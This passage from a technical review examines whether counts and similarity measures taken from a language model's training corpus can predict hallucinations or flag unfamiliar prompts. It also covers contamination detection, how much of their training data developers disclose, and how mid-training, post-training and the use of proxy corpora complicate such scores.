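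In one comparison that comes close to this, the system got 27.6% of questions right with only the first rule switched on, making 0.76 searches per question. A rival that also used the question as its query, but searched once for every question, got 23.7%. The counts apparently helped identify questions where extra passages would do more harm than good. In the complete system, however, raising the cut-off for rare names from an average count of 1,000 to 10 million changed accuracy by at most half a point.

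The researchers also report how often the 7-billion-parameter model was right without any retrieval, grouped by the average count of the names in the question. This measures prediction directly, because no search can repair the answer:

| Average count of the names | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 12.8% |
| 1–10 | 117 | 11.1% |
| 11–50 | 119 | 13.4% |
| 51–100 | 66 | 27.3% |
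| 101–500 | 198 | 23.2% |
| 501–1,000 | 71 | 29.6% |
| 1,001–5,000 | 141 | 24.1% |
| Over 5,000 | 108 | 25.9% |

Accuracy roughly doubles once the average count passes 50, then stays about level. If we treat questions in the same row as ties, these figures give an AUROC of about 0.60 for predicting whether the model answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues found almost the same value with other models, another corpus and a different way of counting. Rare names in a question therefore do predict wrong answers, but only weakly.

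The second rule contributes more. Removing it cost the system 5.1 points, while removing the first cost 2.5.

### Why co-occurrence is one-sided evidence

An answer that links two names is suspect if they never occur together in the corpus, but co-occurrence is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. If the model had named an actress from one of Żuławski's films as his mother, the two names would probably have occurred together, and the rule would have missed the error.

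To measure how often this happens, Min and colleagues took 200 wrong answers from each of two benchmarks and had GPT-5.2-Thinking, an OpenAI model, mark the false sentences. The second rule had caught 52% of them on HotpotQA, another set of questions that require several facts, and 47% on 2WikiMultihopQA. In roughly 60% to 70% of the misses, the names occurred together in the corpus, but the sentence stated the wrong relation between them.

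The researchers then added a search for the whole claim as a phrase, such as a name followed by "directed by" and another name. This raised the share of false sentences caught to 81% and 77% and improved final accuracy by a little over two points. It also increased the number of searches by between 39% and 51%, no doubt partly because true claims often appear in the corpus in different words.

These figures don't include false alarms, because the sample contained only wrong answers. The rule can also flag a true sentence, for example if the model writes "NYC" where the relevant pages have "New York City". The more often this happens, the less informative an alarm is. If the rule catches half of all false sentences and flags 5% of true ones, an alarm multiplies the odds that a sentence is false by ten, while no alarm cuts them roughly in half. If it flags 25% of true sentences instead, an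 alarm only doubles the odds, which may justify a search but not withholding an answer.

The system also helped models whose training data is unpublished. Using the same OLMo-2 counts, it reached 50.0% accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA with Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 35.9% for the best rival method, and 59.7% with GPT-5-chat, compared with 51.0%. Min and colleagues attribute this to the large overlap between web corpora. Another possible explanation is that a claim linking two names that never appear together in four trillion tokens is doubtful whichever model makes it. To that extent, the second rule checks facts against a very large corpus and provides little evidence of what a particular model has seen.

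### Similarity and benchmark accuracy

Counting suits trivia questions because the answer is usually a name. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) asked whether similarity to the pretraining corpus predicts accuracy more generally. They compared n-gram frequency differences, embedding similarity and perplexity.

In the first experiment, the task stayed the same and only the language changed. Pythia-6.9B, which was trained mostly on English text, classified posts as coming from an online forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. It did best on the English posts, which were also the most similar to its corpus. Accuracy declined gradually as the researchers translated more of each post.

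They then gave the model a harder task, which was to say whether each of the same posts was written before or after noon. The texts were nearly as similar to the corpus as before, but the model did no better than chance. A familiarity score for the text can't distinguish between these two tasks.

Across the varied tasks of the BIG-bench Lite benchmark, similarity did not predict accuracy. For Pythia, the correlation between a task's accuracy and its average similarity to the nearest passage in the corpus was 0.08, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.07 with similarity to the nearest thousand passages and 0.09 with the question's perplexity.

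These results make a very strong relation unlikely, but they would not reveal a moderate one. Judging from the reported p-values, there were only about 16 tasks, and the researchers used a strict significance threshold because they ran many tests. A correlation therefore had to be stronger than about 0.7 in either direction to count as significant.

Comparing individual questions is more relevant to a detector because it removes the differences between tasks. Within each task, the questions that Pythia answered correctly were not consistently closer to their nearest passage in the corpus than those it got wrong. Yauney and colleagues do not claim that this disproves a link between similarity and accuracy. They suggest, for example, that all the benchmark questions may be so similar to the corpora that the remaining differences don't matter.

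*LMD3* used the same size of Pythia model and a deduplicated version of the same corpus, and found that the density of nearby training text did predict some results. The two sets of findings are compatible. On the pretraining corpus, *LMD3* found only a weak relation between density and perplexity, and a model may predict a question's words well without being able to answer it. Density did predict accuracy in the experiment with planted test questions, but the planted texts contained the answers, whereas a question's natural neighbours often share only its subject.

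The findings suggest that similar text helps a model when it contains the answer, or when the model would otherwise hardly know the language. In other cases, the difficulty of the task seems to matter more than the presence of similar text.

### Whether the two kinds of score agree

Yauney and colleagues also found that their similarity measures were not significantly correlated with one another across the BIG-bench tasks. By contrast, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found that a statement's perplexity under OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo-2, was highly correlated with the counts of its n-grams in Dolma. Dolma is OLMo's training corpus. Their main conclusions were the same whichever score they used.

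One study tested whether a model's internal activity still distinguishes true statements from false ones when the wording becomes unusual. The researchers added typos to the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them into the word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character. They then trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. With Llama 3.1 8B and simple statements, the classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original wording, but the AUROC fell as the average perplexity of the altered statements rose.

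The two scores probably agreed here, and not in the earlier work, because the prompts varied in a different way. A typo breaks up familiar n-grams and raises the model's perplexity, so distorting a set of statements moves both scores together. BIG-bench tasks differ in length, format and subject, any of which can affect one score without affecting the other. Perplexity may therefore be a reasonable substitute for counts for measuring how unusual the wording is, but not for comparing unrelated tasks.

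Familiar subject matter also did not have the same effect as familiar wording in this experiment. Some topics, such as marketing, held up better under distortion than others, such as history. Haller and colleagues found that how often a topic occurred in the pretraining data did not explain the difference.

### Finding test problems in the training data

Searching the corpus has the clearest advantage when the target is membership. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) planted test problems in finetuning data and tried to detect them. In one experiment, he finetuned Pythia-410M on 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, plus 100 others that he included once, five times or ten times. The detectors then had to distinguish these 100 from another 100 he had left out.

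He also varied how much of the model could change. LoRA, a cheap method of finetuning, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small number of additional ones. The table gives the share of problems that each method classified correctly, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Trainable parameters, relative to model size | Copies of each problem | Perplexity | Min-K% | 3-gram overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
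| 0.19% | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.19% | 10 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 5.9% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 5.9% | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

3-gram overlap gets a perfect score by construction, because the finetuning data contains every planted problem in full. Sela uses this score to confirm that the planting worked, not as a practical detector. It works so well because the finetuning set is tiny, so the problems he left out contain 3-grams that don't occur there. In a web corpus, where over 95% of the 3-grams in Zhang's questions occurred at least once, the same test would mark nearly everything as familiar, and a detector would have to search for long runs instead.

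The likelihood scores depend on how much the model learned from each text. When training changed the model little, perplexity did only slightly better than guessing, although the problems were certainly in the training data. Full finetuning made the problems easy to detect, even when the data held only one copy of each. The model also went through this small dataset three times, so these results don't carry over to pretraining data, where similar scores do barely better than guessing in fair tests.

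Another detector in the study, CDD, uses only the model's output. It generates many answers to the same prompt and checks whether they are almost identical, as they should be if the model has memorised one answer. With Pythia-410M, its accuracy exceeded 0.55 in seven of 27 conditions, compared with 26 for perplexity.

Searching the training data is therefore the better way to find out whether it contained a text, while perplexity is closer to measuring whether training on the text had a lasting effect on the model. Neither result concerns similarity to the training data as a whole, because the planted and omitted problems came from the same collection and were about equally similar to the rest of the data.

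### Detecting inputs from an unfamiliar source

Hofmann and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour distance with perplexity on the task that OOD detectors are meant for. For their summarisation model trained on BBC articles, they measured how far a text's internal vectors were from those of the training texts. These are the AUROCs:

| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity of the summary | Distance of the article | Distance of the summary |
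|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.417 | 0.543 | 0.742 |
| Articles from many publishers | 0.529 | 0.738 | 0.867 |
| Reddit posts | 0.826 | 0.945 | 0.958 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.779 | 0.988 | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.638 | 0.804 | 0.885 |

Distance beat perplexity on every set, though the distance of the article was barely better than guessing for CNN and the Daily Mail.

Perplexity instead beat nearest-neighbour distance when the familiar data was the Pile, a general pretraining corpus, and the model was Pythia-160M. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.653 for nearest-neighbour distance, which did better on only one of the unfamiliar datasets. AP-OOD, the researchers' own method, averaged 0.867.

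The breadth of the Pile may explain the reversal. BBC articles resemble one another, so other kinds of text are noticeably farther away, but the Pile contains so many kinds of text that most inputs are close to something in it. If so, nearest-neighbour distance would work best for models with a narrow job. People need it least for those models, because a list of permitted topics might be enough. But Pythia-160M is very small, and the search results depend on the vectors and on how much of the corpus the index covers.

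This is the closest thing to a direct comparison on inputs labelled as out-of-distribution relative to a known pretraining corpus. No published study appears to test n-gram counts, an embedding search of a complete corpus, and perplexity on the same labelled prompts.

Even if one kind of score clearly won such a comparison, it might still be poor at predicting wrong answers. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 scores on answers from three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. None of the scores involved searching a pretraining corpus. Two of them measured distance from a set of reference texts, which often works well for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they were among the five worst scores in ten of the 12 combinations of model and task. The researchers suggest that a false answer is still typical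 of the model that wrote it, so it needn't be far from the reference texts.

The probability of the whole answer was a strong baseline and takes almost no extra computation, but it was unreliable too. When Llama 2 13B had to stick to a text it was given, the length of its answer predicted unsupported statements with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 scores. Agnimo and colleagues also found that a score's rank on one task was a poor predictor of its rank on another, even for the same model. Anyone predicting errors therefore has to test any candidate score, from the corpus or the model, on the task in question.

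### Access, cost and blind spots

The methods differ as much in what they require as in what they detect:

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact n-gram counts | Training corpus | For OLMo-2, 28 TB of disk and about 100 hours on 128 processors to build the index | Copied text, rare names | Paraphrases, uncommon tasks in common words |
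| Names that never occur together | Training corpus or a similar one | The same index, plus a small model to extract claims | Invented links between names | Wrong relations between names that do occur together |
| Embedding distance | Training corpus and an embedding model | Thousands of processor-hours for a large corpus | Reworded text, missing subjects | Hard questions on common subjects |
| Perplexity of the prompt | The model's probabilities | One reading of the prompt | Unusual wording or style | Unfamiliar text that is repetitive or formulaic |
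| Probability of the answer | The model's probabilities | Almost none once the model has answered | Answers the model is unsure of | Confident errors |
| Distance between internal vectors | The model's internal states and a sample of familiar texts | Processing the sample once | Inputs from a different source | Wrong answers to familiar questions |

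## Unpublished corpora and later training stages

Computing a corpus score requires the corpus, and most developers keep theirs private. Many publish only a model's weights, the file of numbers that lets other people run it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 requirements, such as stating where the pretraining text came from. Of the 27 releases that had open weights but little else, 23 gave the size of the corpus and five adequately explained how the developers acquired it. None of the 27 gave enough information for outsiders to reproduce the data, whereas all 14 of the other releases, which had substantially open data and code, did.

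Developers often publish less information about newer models than about older ones. Meta's report on Llama 1 names each source and its share of the training mixture, while the report on Llama 3.1 gives shares only for broad categories. DeepSeek's first model met six of the 24 requirements, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026, met three. The requirements are strict, so a developer can fail one and still have published something useful. Min and colleagues describe the training data as undisclosed for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which outsiders can use but not download.

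### Models whose data anyone can search

OLMo-2 is the easiest case because public indexes of its data already exist. Ai2 (2025), the non-profit institute that develops OLMo-2 and its successor, Olmo 3, announced that it had released Olmo 3's full pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, which contains 5.9 trillion tokens. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* lists the pretraining mix for the later Olmo 3.1 32B Think, as well as two further mixes of about 100 billion tokens each that the developers used before post-training.

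Other groups have followed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model whose training datasets can all be downloaded, including the example dialogues and the preference pairs, which each contain a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces the data mixtures, the code and a saved copy of the model for every major stage, including reinforcement learning. The newest release is a smaller one, with five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) calls fully open. They are base models, which have had no post-training.

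Such releases are still exceptions. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires. Some companies publish part of their data, and The Decoder's *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model* describes one such release.

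| Model | Training data released | Exact search |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 32B | All stages | Yes, with an existing index |
| Olmo 3 | All stages | Yes |
| Apertus 1.5 | All stages | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Some | In part |
| Llama 3.1 | None, only shares by category | No |
| GPT-5 | None | No |

Even for the first three models, "all stages" covers the files used in training but not the text the models generated during reinforcement learning.

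### One copy in the files, several in training

Developers rarely feed each source to a model exactly once. They repeat the sources they value and use only part of the others, so the number of times a string occurs in the files can differ from the number of times the model read it. The expected number of exposures is

exposures = sum over all sources of (passes over the source × count in the source)

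where

passes = (source's share of the training mixture × total tokens in training) / (tokens in the source)

Suppose a model trains on 1 trillion tokens from two sources. An encyclopedia with 10 billion tokens supplies 4% of the mixture. That is 40 billion tokens, so the model reads the encyclopedia four times. A web collection with 1,920 billion tokens supplies the other 96%, so the model reads half of it. Two names could then compare as follows:

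| Name | Count in encyclopedia | Count in web collection | Total in the files | Expected exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 200 | 450 |
| B | 0 | 300 | 300 | 150 |

In a search of the files, B appears 1.5 times as often as A, but the model was trained on A three times as often as B. Finding a page in the web collection also doesn't show that the model was trained on it, because each page had only a 50% chance of being used.

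The share of each source may not be enough to correct the counts. According to *Dolma 3*, an unofficial summary of the Olmo 3 data, 76.1% of the pretraining mix comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 13.6% from scientific PDFs and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. But the developers also repeated documents they judged to be high quality, so the number of passes can vary within a source. An ordinary count includes these repeats only if the published files are the final mix, with the repeats written out, rather than the pool from which the developers drew it.

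An index can also omit repeats that did occur in training. Liu and colleagues left out the parts of OLMo-2's later training data that had already appeared in its pretraining data when they built OLMoTrace. This suits a tool that shows people where a phrase occurs, but it means the index counts a page used in both stages only once.

### What later stages add

Many developers now insert a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase, typically on more specialised data such as code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. A model may therefore see thousands of assistant-style exchanges before its developers begin what they call post-training.

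Later training stages use far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in mid-training and 45 billion in post-training. A search that left out post-training would still cover more than 99% of these tokens, which makes the omission look harmless.

OLMoTrace's results for OLMo-2 suggest otherwise. Liu and colleagues traced the answers in 98 conversations and recorded which stage the matching documents came from:

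| Stage | Share of OLMo-2 32B's training tokens | Share of matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| Mid-training | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Post-training | 0.03% | 2.4% |

Nearly all matches come from pretraining data, but post-training data supplies about 70 times as many as its share of the tokens would suggest. This doesn't measure how much each stage influenced the answers. Post-training data consists largely of assistant answers, so the model's answers would probably match it more often than other text does, even if the model had learned its phrases elsewhere. The matches are also for answers, while a familiarity test usually scores prompts.

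A small amount of post-training data can still change a model's answers. Ai2's *Going beyond open data* describes a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 that gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August date in post-training examples. The developers concluded that the model may have learned it there, and removed such dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter version. Someone with only the pretraining corpus could have shown that the answer was wrong but could not have found this likely source.

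A match in post-training data may also come from an answer the model was trained to disfavor. Preference training makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, but the files contain both, so a search counts a phrase from a rejected answer as evidence of familiarity. Preference data accounted for 1.5 of the 2.4 percentage points in the OLMoTrace results, more than the example dialogues did. A corpus score that covers these files should at least record whether each match comes from the preferred or the rejected answer.

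Post-training also moves a model's writing away from web text. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings to continue. For each word of a continuation, they found the longest run of text starting there that also appears in an index of public text from before 2023, then averaged the lengths. In all five kinds of writing, from news to fiction, matches were longest on average for human text and shortest for post-trained models' text. So if one assistant writes a prompt for another, the prompt's style may look unfamiliar when compared with a web corpus, even though the second model has had a lot of training on that style.

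Liu, Min and colleagues had found longer matches for continuations by language models than for human writing, the reverse of Anand and colleagues' result for machine and human text. The choice of human texts may explain the difference. Liu, Min and colleagues had removed training documents that overlapped heavily with their test documents, whereas Anand and colleagues report the largest drops where the index and the human texts had close sources in common. Some of those human texts may have been in the index. That would raise the human score but not affect the comparison between base and post-trained models, which is the relevant one here.

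### Text written by other models

Much of the data in later training stages comes from other language models. *Open and Shut*, an essay on what counts as an open model, points out that Ai2 used Qwen to write some of Olmo's mathematics data and took some reasoning examples from GPT-4. Nobody outside the companies can search the corpora behind those two models. The Olmo files contain the text that Qwen wrote, so an exact-string search can still find it. But if a mistake in that text came from a web page in Qwen's training data, the search can trace it only as far as Qwen.

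Some models are trained only on machine-written text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents one with 350 million parameters, whose developers did not release the code that generated the text. A name's frequency on the web would be weak evidence of its frequency in such text, because the developers chose what to generate.

### Training text that nobody keeps

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem for retrieval because the model learns from text it writes during training, which the developers may discard afterwards. The model writes several answers to each task the developers supply, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

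The published files for the reinforcement learning stage contain the tasks, perhaps with reference answers. OLMo-2's files for this stage cover mathematics and following instructions, and none of the documents that OLMoTrace retrieved came from them. The stage could still have had an effect, because the model may have written thousands of solutions to one problem that are not in the files.

Keeping the answers a model generates during training would help, but their counts would still be ambiguous. If a model gives the same wrong answer 900 times and the right one 100 times, and training then suppresses the wrong one, a search of the stored answers would find nine times as many copies of the answer the model has learned to avoid.

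The problem grows when a model is trained on tasks other than writing text. The Decoder reports that Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano Omni in 25 environments, on tasks that included reading charts and clicking on parts of a screen. In such training, the model learns largely from sequences of images and actions, which a text search cannot match.

### What happens to an ordinary chat prompt

A chat program puts markers around each turn and often adds instructions from the operator, so a model rarely receives a user's question alone. These markers are rare on the web outside technical documentation, but they appear in nearly every example dialogue used to train a model for chat.

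Take the France–Brazil question, counted as eight tokens, with 12 tokens of markers and instructions before it and four after it. The whole prompt has 24 tokens and therefore 20 runs of five:

| Position of the five-token run | Number | Found on the web | Found in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the question | 4 | Yes | Perhaps |
| Inside the opening instructions | 8 | No | Yes |
| Across a boundary | 8 | No | Perhaps |

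If only the runs inside the question occur on the web, a search of the pretraining corpus finds 20% of the prompt's runs. Searching the post-training data as well raises this to at least 60% for the same question. With the pretraining search alone, a threshold based on ordinary web text would reject the prompt because of its wrapper, even though the model was trained extensively on that wrapper.

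Scoring the operator's instructions and the question separately is safer than removing the markers and scoring only the question. The simpler method works for a standard wrapper but loses information if the instructions are the unusual part. It is also safer to report each training stage's counts separately, because pooling them would hide the post-training data. A phrase that occurs 1,000 times in OLMo-2's 1.6 billion post-training tokens has a rate of about 0.6 per million there. Across all 4.6 trillion tokens, the same 1,000 occurrences give a rate of 0.0002 per million, which would make a routine instruction look rare.

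### The case for a substitute corpus

If a model's corpus is unpublished, an open one can serve as a proxy. Min and colleagues used counts from OLMo-2's corpus for other models, reasoning that web corpora overlap because developers draw on the same sources, such as Common Crawl, Wikipedia and books. They cite earlier work for this overlap but do not measure it. The most relevant measurement would compare how often the same names appear in two corpora, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for this purpose.

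Two corpora can have similar counts without having a single page in common. Suppose that two corpora of equal size are independent samples from the same source, and that mentions of a name are scattered through them at random. If the expected count is λ, the actual count typically varies by about √λ, and the chance that the name is missing altogether is e^−λ:

| Expected count | Typical variation | Chance of a count of zero |
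|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | Practically none |
| 100 | 10% | Practically none |
| 3 | 58% | 5% |
| 1 | 100% | 37% |

A name that is common in a proxy corpus should also be common in the unpublished training corpus, which is the best argument for using a proxy to estimate broad frequency. But a name missing from the proxy may well be in the training corpus, so a failed search of the proxy is poor evidence that the name is absent from the training data.

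Real corpora will agree less well than this. Mentions of a person cluster because a page about them repeats the name and other sites copy the page. Corpora are also filtered differently, so a corpus of educational pages probably mentions far fewer television show contestants than a general crawl does, and a larger sample would not remove that difference.

The success of Min and colleagues' system with other models does not show how accurate the proxy counts were. With OLMo-2, the system's accuracy hardly depended on the exact cut-off for rare names, so it would probably tolerate large errors in the counts too. Its check on pairs of names may also catch false claims regardless of what a model was trained on.

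### Where a proxy gives the wrong answer

A proxy cannot establish whether a particular text was in the hidden corpus. A detector that uses OLMo-2's corpus as a proxy for Qwen's might label a village bus timetable as unseen because OLMo-2's corpus lacks it, although Qwen's developers may have collected that page. The detector could just as easily label a page as seen because it is in OLMo-2's corpus, although Qwen's developers may have filtered it out. Anand and colleagues likewise treat their index as a stand-in for typical web text, not as evidence of what any model was trained on.

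Private and licensed data is missing from a proxy. If a developer licensed a medical publisher's handbooks, the model might answer questions about a rare drug well even though the open web mentions it only a handful of times. A low count would then lead the operator to seek unnecessary help for the model. Islam and Zaman's requirements cover whether developers used licensed text or data from their own products, but only five of the 27 open-weight releases came with a clear enough account of acquisition methods to meet the criterion.

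Dates cause the most predictable errors. Min and colleagues point out that a corpus from 2024 has no useful information about sports results from 2025 or organisations founded since. The data can also be older than it seems. Ai2 gives December 2022 as the end date of the pretraining data for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. A company that became famous in 2024 might have a count near zero in that corpus but appear often in the training data of a model trained in 2025. An operator can avoid this error by first checking the corpus's end date and not scoring newer names.

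### How to test a proxy

Researchers can test a proxy corpus on a model whose training corpus is open. They score prompts against the proxy and compare the results with scores from the true corpus. For example, they could use OLMo-2's corpus as the proxy for Apertus 1.5's. Both corpora need the same tokenizer and counting rules, or some of the disagreement between the scores would come from the software.

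Testing mostly common names can make a bad proxy look good. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 names, 900 are common and occur in both corpora. Of the 100 rare names, 40 are missing from the true corpus and 60 from the proxy, including 30 that are missing from both. The two corpora agree on whether a name is present in 960 cases, or 96%, but half of the names missing from the proxy are in the true corpus. A useful test would therefore give separate results for common names, rare names and names that became known after the proxy's last date.

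The researcher should also check whether the true counts predict the model's errors better than the proxy counts do. If both predict them equally well, the proxy may be accurate, or both counts may just measure how obscure a question is in general. Names that are common in one corpus and rare in the other would help separate these explanations.

A good result would still overstate how well a proxy works for commercial models. Open developers rely on public datasets, often the same ones, so their corpora probably resemble one another more than they resemble a corpus with licensed books and private conversations. Researchers could simulate this difference by removing a whole source from the proxy. For example, they could test Olmo 3 using its own corpus without the scientific PDFs, which make up 13.6% of the pretraining mix, and count how many technical prompts appear unfamiliar only because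 those documents are missing.
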